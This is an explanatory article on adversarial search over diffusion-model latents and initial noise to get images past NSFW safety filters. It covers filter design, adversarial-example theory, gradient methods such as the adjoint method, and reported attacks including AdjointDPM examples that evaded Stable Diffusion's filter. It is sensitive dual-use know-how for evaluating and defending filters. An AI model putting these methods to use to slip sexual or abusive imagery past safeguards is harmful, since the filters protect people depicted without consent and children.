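# Adversarial search over diffusion latents and initial noise against NSFW image filters

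## How a diffusion model makes an image and where the safety filter looks

A text-to-image diffusion model turns a written prompt into a picture by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps. Companies that offer such models usually add a safety filter, a classifier that inspects the finished image and blocks it if it scores as unsafe. Much of what these filters block is nudity and sexual content, labeled NSFW ("not safe for work"). Classifiers make mistakes, and someone can deliberately search for them. The familiar method is to alter an image's pixels slightly until the classifier gives the wrong answer. A newer method is to alter the numbers from which the model makes the image: the starting noise, the partly denoised stages, or the compressed array that is converted to pixels at the end. Any search over these internal numbers is called latent search.

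### From noise to pixels

Early diffusion models worked directly on pixels, which took a lot of computation. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) estimated that training the strongest ones took 150 to 1,000 days on a V100 graphics processor, and argued that much of this computation went into details people barely perceive. They split the work between two networks. The first, a variational autoencoder (VAE), has an encoder that compresses an image into a smaller array, called the latent, and a decoder that turns a latent back into pixels. The second, the diffusion model itself, works only on latents.

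Stable Diffusion 1.5, an openly downloadable model used in much of the research on safety filters, compresses each image into a latent with 48 times fewer values. According to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, the encoder shrinks height and width by a factor of 8 and stores four numbers at each position. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels therefore goes from 512 × 512 × 3 = 786,432 values to 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384. This compression loses information, and CompVis, which developed the original model, lists the lossy autoencoder as a limitation in its *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*. To keep restored images from going blurry, Rombach and colleagues trained the autoencoder partly against a second network that scored how real small patches looked. The decoder therefore learned to produce plausible local texture.

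A random number generator, started from an integer called the seed, fills a 64 by 64 by 4 array with Gaussian values, which are the initial noise. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors. The denoising network then takes the noisy array, the step number and the prompt vectors, and predicts which part of the array is noise. It learned to do this by training on latents with a known amount of noise mixed in. The prompt influences the prediction through cross-attention layers, in which each position of the latent weighs the prompt vectors by their relevance to it.

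A sampler, the procedure that applies these predictions, uses each one to compute a slightly cleaner latent and feeds it back into the network. Most samplers also use classifier-free guidance to exaggerate the prompt's influence. They compute one prediction with the prompt and one without it, then extrapolate from the second past the first. After tens of steps, the sampler arrives at the final latent. The sequence of partly denoised latents leading to it is the denoising trajectory. The decoder converts the final latent to pixels in a single pass. The safety filter runs after this conversion and receives only the pixels.

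Newer diffusion models have kept this layout. According to MIT lecture slides (2026), Stable Diffusion 3 has 8 billion parameters, uses 50 sampling steps and works in the latent space of a pretrained VAE, like its predecessors. However, it is trained by flow matching, in which the network learns to carry noise to data along straight paths. The ratio of 48 is for the Stable Diffusion 1.5 autoencoder, and other autoencoders can have different ratios. Some current image generators are not diffusion models. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) treats multimodal language models that produce images as a separate and growing class, and results about diffusion latents may not apply to them.

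### Samplers with and without fresh noise

Whether the initial noise settles the picture depends on the sampler. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, wrote one formula that covers both cases. Let $x_t$ be the array at step $t$, with $t$ counting down to zero, and let $\epsilon_\theta(x_t)$ be the noise that the network predicts in it. The number $\alpha_t$ gives the share of signal at that step: near 0 at the start of generation and 1 at the end. The next array is then

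$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\left(\frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\right) + \sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}-\sigma_t^2}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t) + \sigma_t\,\epsilon_t$$

The large bracket is the network's current estimate of the clean result. The middle term puts back some of the predicted noise, since the next array should be only partly denoised. The last term adds new random noise $\epsilon_t$, scaled by $\sigma_t$.

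Setting $\sigma_t$ to zero at every step gives the deterministic sampler known as DDIM. It adds no randomness after the initial noise is drawn, so the same initial noise, prompt and settings always produce the same image. *AdjointDPM* (Pan, Liew and colleagues, 2023) writes the output as a function $x_0 = \Phi(x_T, c, \epsilon_\theta)$ of the initial noise $x_T$, the prompt $c$ and the network $\epsilon_\theta$. When the prompt and network are fixed, the image depends only on the noise. *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (2026) also relies on this determinism in studying how to recover the initial noise from an image.

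Searching over the initial noise is better than guessing only if similar noise tends to produce similar images. Song and colleagues found that images made from the same initial noise shared high-level features even when the number of steps differed, and that moving gradually from one noise array to another produced a meaningful blend of the two images. The function from noise to image is also differentiable, so a searcher with the model's weights can calculate how each noise value affects a score computed on the finished image.

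A stochastic sampler keeps $\sigma_t$ above zero and draws a new array at each step, so one initial noise can lead to many different images. Pan and colleagues recount an earlier result that each stochastic process of this kind has a deterministic counterpart with the same distribution of arrays at every noise level. In theory, then, both kinds of sampler produce the same range of images in the same proportions, but the starting noise determines the particular image only in the deterministic sampler.

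The extra random draws make a search harder for someone who cannot control them, because a starting array that worked once may not work again. Controlling them gives the search roughly 800,000 more numbers to vary over 50 steps. The draws come from a random number generator, so fixing the seed on the same software makes even a stochastic run repeatable.

### What the filter is for and how it decides

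Safety filters exist because image models can produce sexual pictures of real people without their consent, and sexual pictures of children. Stable Diffusion's developers trained it on a dataset that contains adult material, and CompVis warned that the model was not fit for use in products without additional safety mechanisms. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) cites the explicit AI-generated images of the singer Taylor Swift that spread widely in January 2024. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF, 2026), a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse material from the internet, found 6,310 AI-generated images of such abuse in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025, as Pandey (2026) reported in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*. IWF's *Hundreds of kids say their images have been turned into AI-abuse* covers British under-18s who reported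 nude or sexual images of themselves and said they were fake or manipulated. An output filter cannot stop someone who runs a model privately without one, but on a hosted service it is the last check before a picture reaches the user.

The filter that ships with Stable Diffusion compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place items in a space where similar things are close together. It uses CLIP, a model that places images and text in the same space. The filter embeds the finished image, measures how close it is to each stored concept, and compares each result with a threshold that the developers set by hand for that concept. According to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5* page, the developers hid the concepts to make reverse-engineering less likely. Qu and colleagues still put the number of concepts at 20.

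Trained classifiers learn the boundary between safe and unsafe from labelled images. NudeNet, which detects nudity, learned only from such images and does not build on a general-purpose vision model. Other filters combine the two approaches. Q16, which also covers violence and other disturbing content, takes its image features from CLIP but compares them with two text embeddings that its developers optimized on labelled images. *ShieldCLIP* (2026) still uses both of these older tools to label its training images, and counts an image as unsafe if either one flags it.

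The most recent type of filter is a vision-language model, which takes an image and a written policy and answers in words. *LlavaGuard* (2024) returns a safety rating, a category and a rationale, and an operator can change the policy without retraining the model. In *SafeVision*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025) judged large general models too slow and expensive for filtering at scale, and found that small ones often did worse than ordinary classifiers. Their specialized model takes about 300 milliseconds per image and reached 92.0% accuracy on a test set they built.

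Even before anyone attacks them, these filters vary a lot in accuracy. Leng and colleagues used OpenAI's Moderation API, a commercial classifier, as their main judge of unsafe images because it agreed most with human labels. In tests by Qu and colleagues, filters detected sexual and shocking images fairly well, with an average F1 score (a combined measure of missed images and false alarms) close to 0.8, but they scored below 0.6 on hate, harassment and self-harm. The three annotators in that project also disagreed on some labels, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

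Commercial services combine the output filter with other checks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes checks on the request before generation, then a multimodal reasoning model that examines both the inputs and the final image. For video, OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* describes additional classifiers specifically for child sexual abuse material. OpenAI tested the image safeguards together on prompts written to provoke violations. For sexual content, the safeguards blocked 89.1% of attempts with its GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst model, while 10.4% produced a safe image and 0.52% produced an unsafe image that would have reached the user. The test varied only what a user can type or request, so it doesn't show what would happen if someone could adjust the latent.

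### Adversarial examples, access and transfer

An adversarial example is an input made to be misclassified while people still see its true content, such as a photograph that still looks like a beagle but that a classifier labels "teapot". For an attack on an image filter, this means the image must still show the unsafe content. Leng and colleagues found that diffusion models often answered complicated unsafe prompts with garbled images, and that the Moderation API passed 99.4% of them as safe. Those images weren't adversarial examples, because they contained nothing unsafe to detect. The attack success rate, the share of attempts after which the classifier gives the wrong answer, therefore means little unless somebody also checks what the images show.

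How hard it is to make an adversarial example depends on what the attacker knows. An attacker with white-box access knows a model's weights and can use them to compute gradients, which measure how a small change in each input number would change the output. *Responsible Diffusion* (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of threats to diffusion models, contrasts this with black-box access, where the attacker sees only the generated images, and with an intermediate gray-box setting, where the attacker can also extract the result of each denoising step. It describes the black-box setting as the hardest and the most realistic. These categories describe access to the generator, but latent search also involves the filter, and an attacker may well have the weights of only one of the two.

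An adversarial example transfers when it succeeds against a classifier it was not made for. An attacker without the weights of a service's filter can build examples against a public filter and hope they also fool the service's. A claim that latent search threatens hosted services depends heavily on transfer, because those services do not usually publish their filters.

Some filters are also easier to fool than others. Qu and colleagues changed pixels to attack the filters they tested, and found vision-language models more resilient than conventional classifiers, though still vulnerable to white-box attacks. Classifiers trained from scratch, such as NudeNet, were the least resilient. Most of the filters were also easier to fool on AI-generated images than on real photographs under the same limit on pixel changes.

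### What a latent search can change

The table compares the pixel attack with latent search at each of the three places it can act, for a 512 by 512 image in Stable Diffusion 1.5.

| What changes | Numbers available | What lies between the change and the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 786,432 | Nothing |
| Final latent | 16,384 | The decoder |
| Denoising trajectory | 16,384 at each step | The remaining denoising steps and the decoder |
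| Initial noise | 16,384 | Every denoising step and the decoder |

A pixel attack needs no generator and works on any photograph. The attacker can change any pixel value, but normally limits the size of the change so that the picture looks the same. The changes can form a faint pattern that no camera or image model would produce.

Changes to the final latent pass through the decoder. Each latent value affects a whole patch of pixels, and the images the decoder can produce form a set of at most 16,384 dimensions in a 786,432-dimensional space, so most arrangements of pixels are impossible to produce. Changes to the trajectory also pass through the denoising network, which may remove an odd feature as noise or develop it into part of the scene. The earlier the change, the more steps remain in which either can happen.

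A search over the initial noise looks for a new starting point instead of editing an image. From that starting point, the unmodified model, run as usual, produces an image that the filter misclassifies. This image may differ from the original in pose, background or composition, so a cap on pixel differences makes little sense, and the searcher needs another way to check that the content is still there.

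Opinions differ on how much of a threat latent search is. One view is that it exposes a weakness in output filtering, because a generator can produce images that keep their content and still pass the filter. Another is that the generator limits the search, because the decoder and the denoising steps remove or reshape most of the changes that would mislead a classifier. A third is that the question rarely arises in practice, because people who use a hosted service rarely control its latents or noise, and people who run a model themselves can run it without the filter.

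## The case that latent search exposes a weakness in output filtering

A safety filter is a learned classifier, so it misclassifies some images, and latent search is a way to find them. Most filters are differentiable, like the generator, so someone who has the weights of both can use the gradient of the filter's score to decide how to change the initial noise.

An image found by latent search is one the generator can produce, and it has no added pixel pattern for a defender to detect or blur away. If the image passes the filter but still shows content the filter should block, the filter has failed on the kind of input it was built to check. This argument holds only if the filter makes mistakes on images the generator can produce and a search can find those mistakes with reasonable effort.

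### Are there mistakes inside the generator's range?

Natural images fill only a small part of the space of all possible pixel arrays, and researchers often call this part the image manifold. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) confirmed that ordinary pixel attacks leave the manifold, but also found adversarial examples on it, even when a generative model only approximated its shape. A classifier's resistance to these examples was closely related to its accuracy on new images. This suggests that on-manifold examples are much like ordinary test errors, and that latent search is an efficient way to find images a filter would get wrong anyway. Training on such examples improved accuracy, so defenders can use the same search.

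We can also expect small changes to a latent to have large effects, because they add up across its many numbers. In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) assumed an ideal generator, whose images always belong to the requested class, and a classifier score that depends roughly linearly on the $m$ numbers in the latent. If a searcher moves every number by a small amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by roughly $\epsilon m$ when the weights are around 1 in size. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 16,384 numbers in its latent, so moving each by 0.01 would have the same effect as moving a single one by about 164. A Gaussian value is rarely more than 3 from zero, so no single value could move that far and still look like noise.

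Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, dropped the assumption of linearity. Let $g$ be a generator whose input $z$ is Gaussian noise, and let $f$ be any classifier. They defined robustness in the latent space as the length of the smallest change to the noise that changes the classifier's decision:

$$r_Z(z) = \min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{such that} \quad f(g(z+r)) \neq f(g(z))$$

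If no class covers more than half of the generated images, then

$$P(r_Z \le \eta) \ge 1 - \sqrt{\pi/2}\; e^{-\eta^2/2}$$

For $\eta = 2$ the right-hand side is 0.83, so at least 83% of noise arrays lie within a distance of 2 from one that gets a different label. The typical length of a noise array is the square root of its number of values, which is 128 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, so a distance of 2 is a change of about 1.6%. The proof uses the geometric fact that, among all regions containing a given share of Gaussian noise, one with a flat boundary has the fewest other points nearby.

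Filters usually handle less balanced cases, which a more general form of the theorem also covers. Suppose a prompt asks for a beagle and the classifier labels 99% of the resulting images "beagle". The theorem then implies that about 95% of the noise arrays behind those images lie within a distance of 4, or 3% of their typical length, of an array whose image gets a different label. A random step of this size would rarely reach such an array, because in 16,384 dimensions almost all of the step would go in irrelevant directions, so the searcher needs the gradient to find the right one.

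However, the theorem shows only that a small change can alter a classifier's decision, and the new decision may be correct. If 1% of the images from the beagle prompt show some other dog, the small change may lead to one of them. The bound holds for every classifier, including a perfect one, so it can't establish that mistakes exist. Fawzi and colleagues similarly concluded that if human vision is robust to small changes, smooth generators with high-dimensional latents can't be an accurate model of natural images.

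*Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (2020) used generated images to compare this kind of theoretical limit with the best robust classifiers of the time. The classifiers fell far short of the limit, and the paper concluded that claims of inevitable adversarial examples do not apply to real image distributions. This suggests that the weakness in output filtering is a defect of particular filters that better training could reduce. Experiments are needed to determine whether a given filter makes such mistakes, and how many.

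### From GANs to diffusion models

The first experiments used generative adversarial networks (GANs), which turn a random latent into an image in a single pass. Song, Kushman and colleagues credited an earlier attack that searched near the GAN latent of an existing image, but their own attack made images from scratch. It started with a random latent and a class, such as the digit 3, then adjusted the latent until the target classifier labeled the image as a different digit. The search stayed close to the starting latent, and a second classifier checked that the image still belonged to the intended class.

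They called the results unrestricted adversarial examples because there was no limit on pixel changes. To check the content, they had five crowd workers label each image or reject it as not a proper member of any class, and they used the majority decision.

Two of the attacked digit classifiers had certificates, which are mathematical guarantees against pixel changes up to a set size. No attack within that size could succeed on more than 35.0% of images for one classifier and 5.8% for the other. Latent search produced images that each classifier got wrong, and people recognized the intended digit in 86.6% and 88.8% of them, respectively. For the digit 1, those rates were only 48.3% and 57.3%. The guarantees still held, but they didn't cover images made this way.

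Classifiers trained on pixel-based adversarial examples did no better against latent search, which succeeded in 84.2% to 91.1% of attempts on two sets of digits and one of faces. Pixel attacks on the same classifiers succeeded in 10.4% to 59.9% of attempts, but the comparison is loose because those attacks had a size limit and could aim for any wrong label. This is the best early evidence that latent search exposes a weakness in output filtering, because people checked the images' content and defences built for pixel attacks gave little protection.

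People could often tell the adversarial images from real ones. In a test that showed the two side by side, they picked out the adversarial image 76.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For pixel attacks strong enough to have a similar success rate, they did so 92.9% of the time. The images also had limited success against other classifiers. When Song, Kushman and colleagues tested the confirmed digit images on them, at most 22.9% succeeded, or 37.0% if the search could also add a little pixel noise.

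GANs worked less well on detailed photographs. *AdvDiff* (Dai, Liang and Xiao, 2023) argued that a GAN learns to handle only ordinary Gaussian latents, so it may not handle one altered by a classifier's gradient. GAN latents also have relatively few dimensions, which makes the image very sensitive to each one. The search often distorted the picture, or changed its subject to the target class, which made the classifier's new label correct.

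AdvDiff searches during a diffusion model's denoising process. After each step, it shifts the partly denoised array slightly toward the label the attacker wants the classifier to assign. These shifts add up over many steps, so each can be small. After finishing the image, AdvDiff uses the classifier's gradient on it to adjust the initial noise, then generates again. Dai and colleagues measured precision, an automatic estimate of the share of images that look realistic, on ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes. Attacking through a GAN called BigGAN lowered precision from 0.95 to 0.81, while AdvDiff lowered its diffusion model's precision from 0.94 to 0.90.

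The table gives success rates for images made to fool the image classifier ResNet-50. AutoAttack changes pixels. The targeted version of AdvDiff aims for one chosen wrong label, and the untargeted version accepts any wrong label. DiffPure is a defence that adds noise to an image, then removes the noise with a diffusion model before classification.

| Classifier that receives the image | AutoAttack | AdvDiff, targeted | AdvDiff, untargeted |
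|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 95.1% | 99.8% | 99.5% |
| ResNet-50 behind DiffPure | 22.2% | 41.6% | 75.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 32.5% | 20.5% | 52.0% |
| Inception v3 | 38.6% | 14.9% | 42.7% |
| ViT-B | 9.3% | 17.8% | 36.0% |
| BEiT | 45.3% | 78.8% | 81.5% |

AdvDiff almost always fooled the classifier whose gradient it used, taking about 9 seconds per image. It also survived purification more often than the pixel attack, which is consistent with the idea that its changes are part of the picture rather than a faint pattern on top. The targeted version transferred poorly to three of the four other classifiers, and on two of them it did worse than the pixel attack. The untargeted version transferred better than the pixel attack to all four, but it reduced image quality more.

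Fawzi and colleagues proved that if two classifiers rarely disagree, then for most images some small change fools both. The proof does not show how to find such a change, and a search against one classifier may well end at a change that fools only that classifier.

In *Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) designed a method, Adversarial Content Attack, mainly for transfer. It uses Stable Diffusion to represent the natural-image manifold. It takes an existing photograph, runs the denoising process in reverse to find noise that reproduces it, and makes a bounded change to that noise. The altered image may differ in shape, texture and colour at once, whereas earlier unrestricted attacks usually changed one of these. On average, the attack transferred 13.3% to 50.4% better than earlier attacks to normally trained classifiers, and 16.8% to 48.0% better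 to defended ones.

### Computing a gradient through every denoising step

These diffusion attacks are approximate solutions to a problem that has nothing to do with attacks as such. Pan and colleagues stated it in general form, using the function $\Phi$ from noise to image. For a fixed prompt $c$ and network $\epsilon_\theta$, the task is to find

$$\min_{x_T} L(\Phi(x_T, c, \epsilon_\theta))$$

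Here $L$ is any differentiable loss on the finished image, a number that shrinks as the image gets closer to what the searcher wants. It could measure how far the image's style is from that of a reference painting, or how unsure a classifier is that the image shows a terrier. The searcher draws noise, generates an image, calculates the loss and its gradient, adjusts the noise and repeats.

By the chain rule, the gradient is a product with one factor for each denoising step:

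$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_T} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_0}\,\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial x_1}\cdots\frac{\partial x_{T-1}}{\partial x_T}$$

Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for such gradients, works through this product from the image back to the noise. To calculate each factor, it needs the values of the network's layers at that step. These are usually all stored during generation, so memory use grows in proportion to the number of steps. Wallace, Gokul and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-End Diffusion Latent Optimization Improves Classifier Guidance*, put the requirement at nearly a terabyte for 50 steps, or about 20 GB per step. Training a diffusion model avoids this problem because each training example involves a single denoising prediction.

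The simplest way around the problem is to avoid computing the full product. Many guidance methods estimate the finished image from a partly denoised one in a single step and calculate the loss on that estimate. Early in the process, the estimate is blurry and may look little like the final image, so the gradient can point the wrong way. Adversarial Content Attack generates the complete image but replaces the combined effect of all the denoising steps with a constant. This would be exact if the predicted noise did not depend on the input, but it does, and the constant omits that dependence.

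Checkpointing stores only some of the values and recalculates the others when needed, so the gradient is still exact. According to Wallace and colleagues, keeping memory constant this way multiplies the computation for each backward pass by the number of steps.

The adjoint method also recalculates values but treats denoising as a continuous process. With a deterministic sampler, the denoising steps approximate the solution of an ordinary differential equation (ODE), $dx/dt = s(x_t, t)$, where $s$ contains the network and $t$ runs from $T$ down to 0. The adjoint $a(t) = \partial L / \partial x_t$ measures how much the final loss would change if the array at time $t$ changed slightly. The searcher wants the adjoint at $t = T$, but it is easy to calculate at $t = 0$, where it depends only on the finished image and the loss.

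Over a short time $h$, the sampler moves from $x_t$ to $x_{t-h} \approx x_t - h\,s(x_t, t)$. Applying the chain rule to this one step gives

$$a(t) \approx a(t-h)\left(I - h\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial x}\right)$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Moving $a(t-h)$ to the left, dividing by $h$ and letting $h$ shrink to zero turns this into a second differential equation:

$$\frac{da}{dt} = -a(t)\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial x}$$

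Solving the adjoint equation from the image back to the noise gives $a(T)$, the gradient with respect to the initial noise. A one-dimensional case shows that this works. If $s = x$, generation from $t = 1$ to $t = 0$ multiplies the starting value, and any small change to it, by 0.37. The adjoint equation becomes $da/dt = -a$, and solving it from 0 to 1 also multiplies the adjoint by 0.37.

The second equation needs $x_t$ at each moment. *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Chen, Rubanova and colleagues, 2018), which brought this method from control theory to neural networks, solves the original equation backwards alongside it. The computer starts from the finished image and reconstructs each earlier array. It keeps only the current array, the current adjoint and what it needs for one evaluation of the network, so memory doesn't grow with the number of steps. Automatic differentiation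 calculates the product of the adjoint and the huge matrix $\partial s/\partial x$ directly, without writing out the matrix, in about the time of one network evaluation.

Early versions of that paper reported that the backward solution needed about half as many network evaluations as the forward one. A 2026 correction attributed this figure to a logging bug and gave a median ratio of about 0.8 for the model tested.

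The memory saving can reduce accuracy slightly, because a computer solves both equations in finite steps and the reconstructed path can drift from the one that generation followed. *Lecture notes on rough paths and applications to machine learning* (2024) recommends adjoint methods mainly when memory is the limiting factor, because they are usually slightly slower than direct backpropagation and can introduce small errors.

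AdjointDPM, Pan and colleagues' version for diffusion models, reduces these errors by rewriting the denoising equation. Part of the equation only rescales the array and can be solved exactly, so the solver has to approximate only the network's contribution. On small CIFAR-10 images, this improved FID from 9.50 to 4.36 with ten network evaluations. FID measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better. The test measured image quality and did not check the accuracy of the gradients.

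In a follow-up, *Towards Accurate Guided Diffusion Sampling through Symplectic Adjoint Method* (2023), Pan, Yan and colleagues found that the plain adjoint method was still too inaccurate when the solver took only four or five steps, so they reused the arrays from the forward pass instead of reconstructing them. *AdjointDEIS* (2024) develops solvers specifically for the adjoint equations of diffusion models.

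A slightly wrong gradient matters less to an attacker than to a scientist taking a measurement, because the attacker uses it only to choose the next noise to try, then generates the image and checks the filter's output. Gradient errors can waste attempts or stall the search, but they can't make a failed attempt count as a success. The results of AdvDiff and Adversarial Content Attack also show that rough gradients are often good enough.

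### Steering toward a dog breed

Stable Diffusion's training captions often say "dog" without naming the breed, so when the prompt asks for a Cairn terrier, the model may draw a dog with the wrong shape or coat. Pan and colleagues used AdjointDPM with a breed classifier to correct this. They calculated how the classifier's score for the desired breed depended on the noisy arrays, adjusted those arrays to raise the score, and repeated the process without changing the model's weights.

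The AdjointDPM paper compares its method with Wallace and colleagues' DOODL, which gets exact gradients in a different way. DOODL denoises two linked arrays, using each to help update the other. Its update rules can be reversed with algebra, so it can recover every earlier pair of arrays from the final pair instead of storing them all. To calculate the gradient for one initial noise array in Stable Diffusion 1.5, AdjointDPM needed 19.63 GB of memory and DOODL needed 23.24 GB, mostly because of its second array. Both fit on a single 32 GB graphics card, so memory isn't a serious obstacle for anyone who has the weights of the generator and the classifier.

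On a dataset of dog photographs, AdjointDPM lowered FID by 7.1% compared with unguided Stable Diffusion, and DOODL lowered it by 5.3%. The gains are modest, but the full gradient seems to matter. In Wallace and colleagues' own tests, DOODL improved FID for birds, dogs and aircraft, while guidance from one-step estimates worsened it for all three.

The example also complicates the weakness view. The classifier's score rose because the dogs actually looked more like the desired breed. Wallace and colleagues chose to optimize latents partly because changes to them tend to be meaningful, whereas changes to pixels can raise a classifier's score without visibly changing the picture. If that holds for safety filters too, a search that lowers the filter's score may do so by removing the unsafe content.

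### The AdjointDPM audit

Pan and colleagues then used the method in reverse to search for images that a classifier would get wrong. In the quantitative part of this audit, they used a smaller diffusion model trained on 128-by-128-pixel ImageNet images, with ResNet-50 as the classifier. The diffusion model denoises pixels directly, so the test did not involve a decoder like Stable Diffusion's.

They picked ten classes at random and generated images of them. If ResNet-50 recognized the intended class in an image, they chose a wrong class and searched for nearby noise that would produce an image ResNet-50 assigned to that wrong class. They limited how far each noise value could move, aiming to keep the new image similar to the old one.

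Of 830 samples, 51.2% (about 425) were misclassified. Pan and colleagues published separate rates for five classes: 45.3% for school buses, 52.6% for warplanes, 58.2% for toasters, 63.9% for boxer dogs and 75.8% for basketballs. Warplanes are missing from the paper's list of the ten classes, so the list and the published rates don't fully match. If the samples were spread evenly over the listed classes, the six without published rates averaged about 45%. The choice of subject therefore seems to affect the misclassification rate considerably.

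The audit shows that a search through the whole denoising process can often find images that an ordinary classifier gets wrong. It is weaker evidence than the GAN experiments in one respect, because success meant only that ResNet-50 gave a wrong label, and Pan and colleagues reported no human check that a school bus, for example, still looked like one. They also didn't report how often random noise within the same limits would have changed the label, so it is unclear how much the gradient contributed.

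The rate can't be used as an estimate for safety filters either. ResNet-50 chooses among 1,000 classes, many of them similar, while a filter usually makes a much coarser decision. Fawzi and colleagues' bound also gets stronger as the number of equally common classes grows, so a small change should be more likely to alter the label when there are a thousand classes than when there are only "safe" and "unsafe".

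Pan and colleagues also applied AdjointDPM to the NSFW filter that comes with Stable Diffusion and showed example images that got past it. The examples establish that some initial noises lead to images this early filter misses, and that someone with the weights of both models could find such noises. Pan and colleagues did not report a success rate or measure how common these noises are.

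## The case that the generator limits the search

The second view of latent search is that many of the changes that would best mislead a classifier are ones the generator can't produce.

No single author holds this view in full, so this section assembles it from work on defences, the geometry of autoencoders and attacks restricted to a few directions, most of which doesn't concern safety filters. An early version appears in *Defense-GAN* (2018), a defence that replaces each incoming image with a similar one that a GAN can generate. Ordinary images are expected to lie close to the generator's range and adversarial ones farther away. Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026) came close to the view in *Latent Transfer Attack*, which changes a photograph's latent in Stable Diffusion's autoencoder. Among their method's limitations, they warned that the decoder may exclude some effective changes, especially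 those that need fine pixel patterns. Their attack still usually succeeded, and they did not argue that latent search is harmless.

Fawzi and colleagues pointed out that restricting the search to the generator's range can never reduce the pixel change needed to fool a classifier, because a pixel attacker can make any image that the generator can make. How much the restriction increases that change is an open question.

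### How a small latent change reaches the filter

The Jacobian of the decoder, written $J$, is a table with one row for each pixel value and one column for each latent value. Each entry gives the rate at which one pixel value changes as one latent value changes. For Stable Diffusion 1.5 at 512 by 512 pixels, $J$ has 786,432 rows and 16,384 columns. A small latent change $dz$ alters the pixels by about

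$$dx \approx J\,dz$$

Let $g$ be the gradient of the classifier's score with respect to the pixels. The score then changes by about

$$g^\top dx \approx g^\top J\,dz = (J^\top g)^\top dz$$

The classifier's response to latent changes therefore depends on $J^\top g$, which has only 16,384 entries. If each latent value can change by at most $\epsilon$, the score can change by at most $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of those entries.

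The decoder blocks the search completely only where $J^\top g$ is zero, because there no small pixel change the decoder can make has a first-order effect on the score. Anywhere else, some latent direction lowers the score. For the product to be zero, 16,384 sums must all cancel, which is unlikely unless someone designed the filter around the decoder. So we should expect the decoder to weaken the search rather than block it.

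For a search over the initial noise, $J$ is the product of the decoder's Jacobian and one Jacobian for each denoising step. *Isometric Representation Learning for Disentangled Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2024) notes that calculating the full product can take a lot of computation, but a search needs only its effect on $g$. The denoising steps may shrink a change, but they don't reduce the number of dimensions, because the noise in a standard diffusion model has as many values as the data it becomes (*The Spacetime of Diffusion Models*, 2025). The reduction in dimensions therefore comes entirely from the decoder.

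### A four-pixel example

Suppose a decoder turns two latent values into a row of four pixels by copying each one: $(z_1, z_1, z_2, z_2)$. A classifier multiplies the four pixels by fixed weights, adds the results and labels the row "striped cloth" if the total is high enough. Because the classifier is linear, its gradient $g$ is the list of weights. An attacker may change each pixel value, or each latent value, by at most 0.1.

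| Classifier weights | $J^\top g$ | Largest score change from pixels | Largest score change from latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | (0, 0) | 0.4 | 0 |
| (1, −0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The first classifier responds only to stripes one pixel wide. A pixel attacker can draw them by raising the first and third pixels and lowering the other two. The decoder can't, because it always gives the two neighbouring pixels in each pair the same value. The second classifier also responds slightly to overall brightness, which the decoder can change.

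Allowing larger moves helps only against the second classifier. If both latent values may move by 0.3, its score changes by 0.3, as much as in the pixel attack, but the whole row becomes visibly brighter or darker. Most latent searches don't strictly limit pixel differences, so a small $J^\top g$ mainly means that the image has to change more.

Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) proved a general version of this for linear classifiers in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* When the limit applies to each value separately, the smallest change that reaches the threshold is the score's distance from the threshold divided by the sum of the absolute values in $J^\top g$. If the second classifier's score is 0.15 from the threshold, a pixel attacker has to change each pixel value by 0.05, and a latent search has to change each latent value by 0.15.

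In this example $J$ is the same everywhere, but in a real generator it changes from one latent to the next, so a search that finds no useful direction at one point may find one a little farther on. In *Geometric Decoupling*, Liang, Chen and Lai (2026) moved gradually between pairs of initial noise arrays and recorded the final latents. These sometimes jumped abruptly, and more so when the prompt led the model to produce images unlike its training data. The formula $J\,dz$ can't predict such jumps. A jump may also change what the image shows, in which case the classifier's new label could be correct.

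### Why fine texture is hardest to reach

In Stable Diffusion 1.5, each patch of 8 by 8 pixels has 192 colour values but only four latent values. The decoder also uses neighbouring positions, but it can't set those 192 values independently. Its training favoured patterns that people notice, such as shapes, edges and plausible surfaces. Pixel attacks tend to exploit patterns that people overlook, which often alternate sharply from one pixel to the next, and the one-pixel stripes in the example are the simplest case.

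Autoencoders can lose fine detail such as small lettering. In *Efficient Scene-Text Refinement via Pixel-Space Grouped Image Generation* (2026), a character about 20 pixels high became hard to recognize after passing through the autoencoders of Stable Diffusion, FLUX.1 and Qwen-Image. The encoder may have caused some of that loss, though, so the test doesn't rule out that another latent would decode to the correct character. A latent search can try latents that the encoder would never produce.

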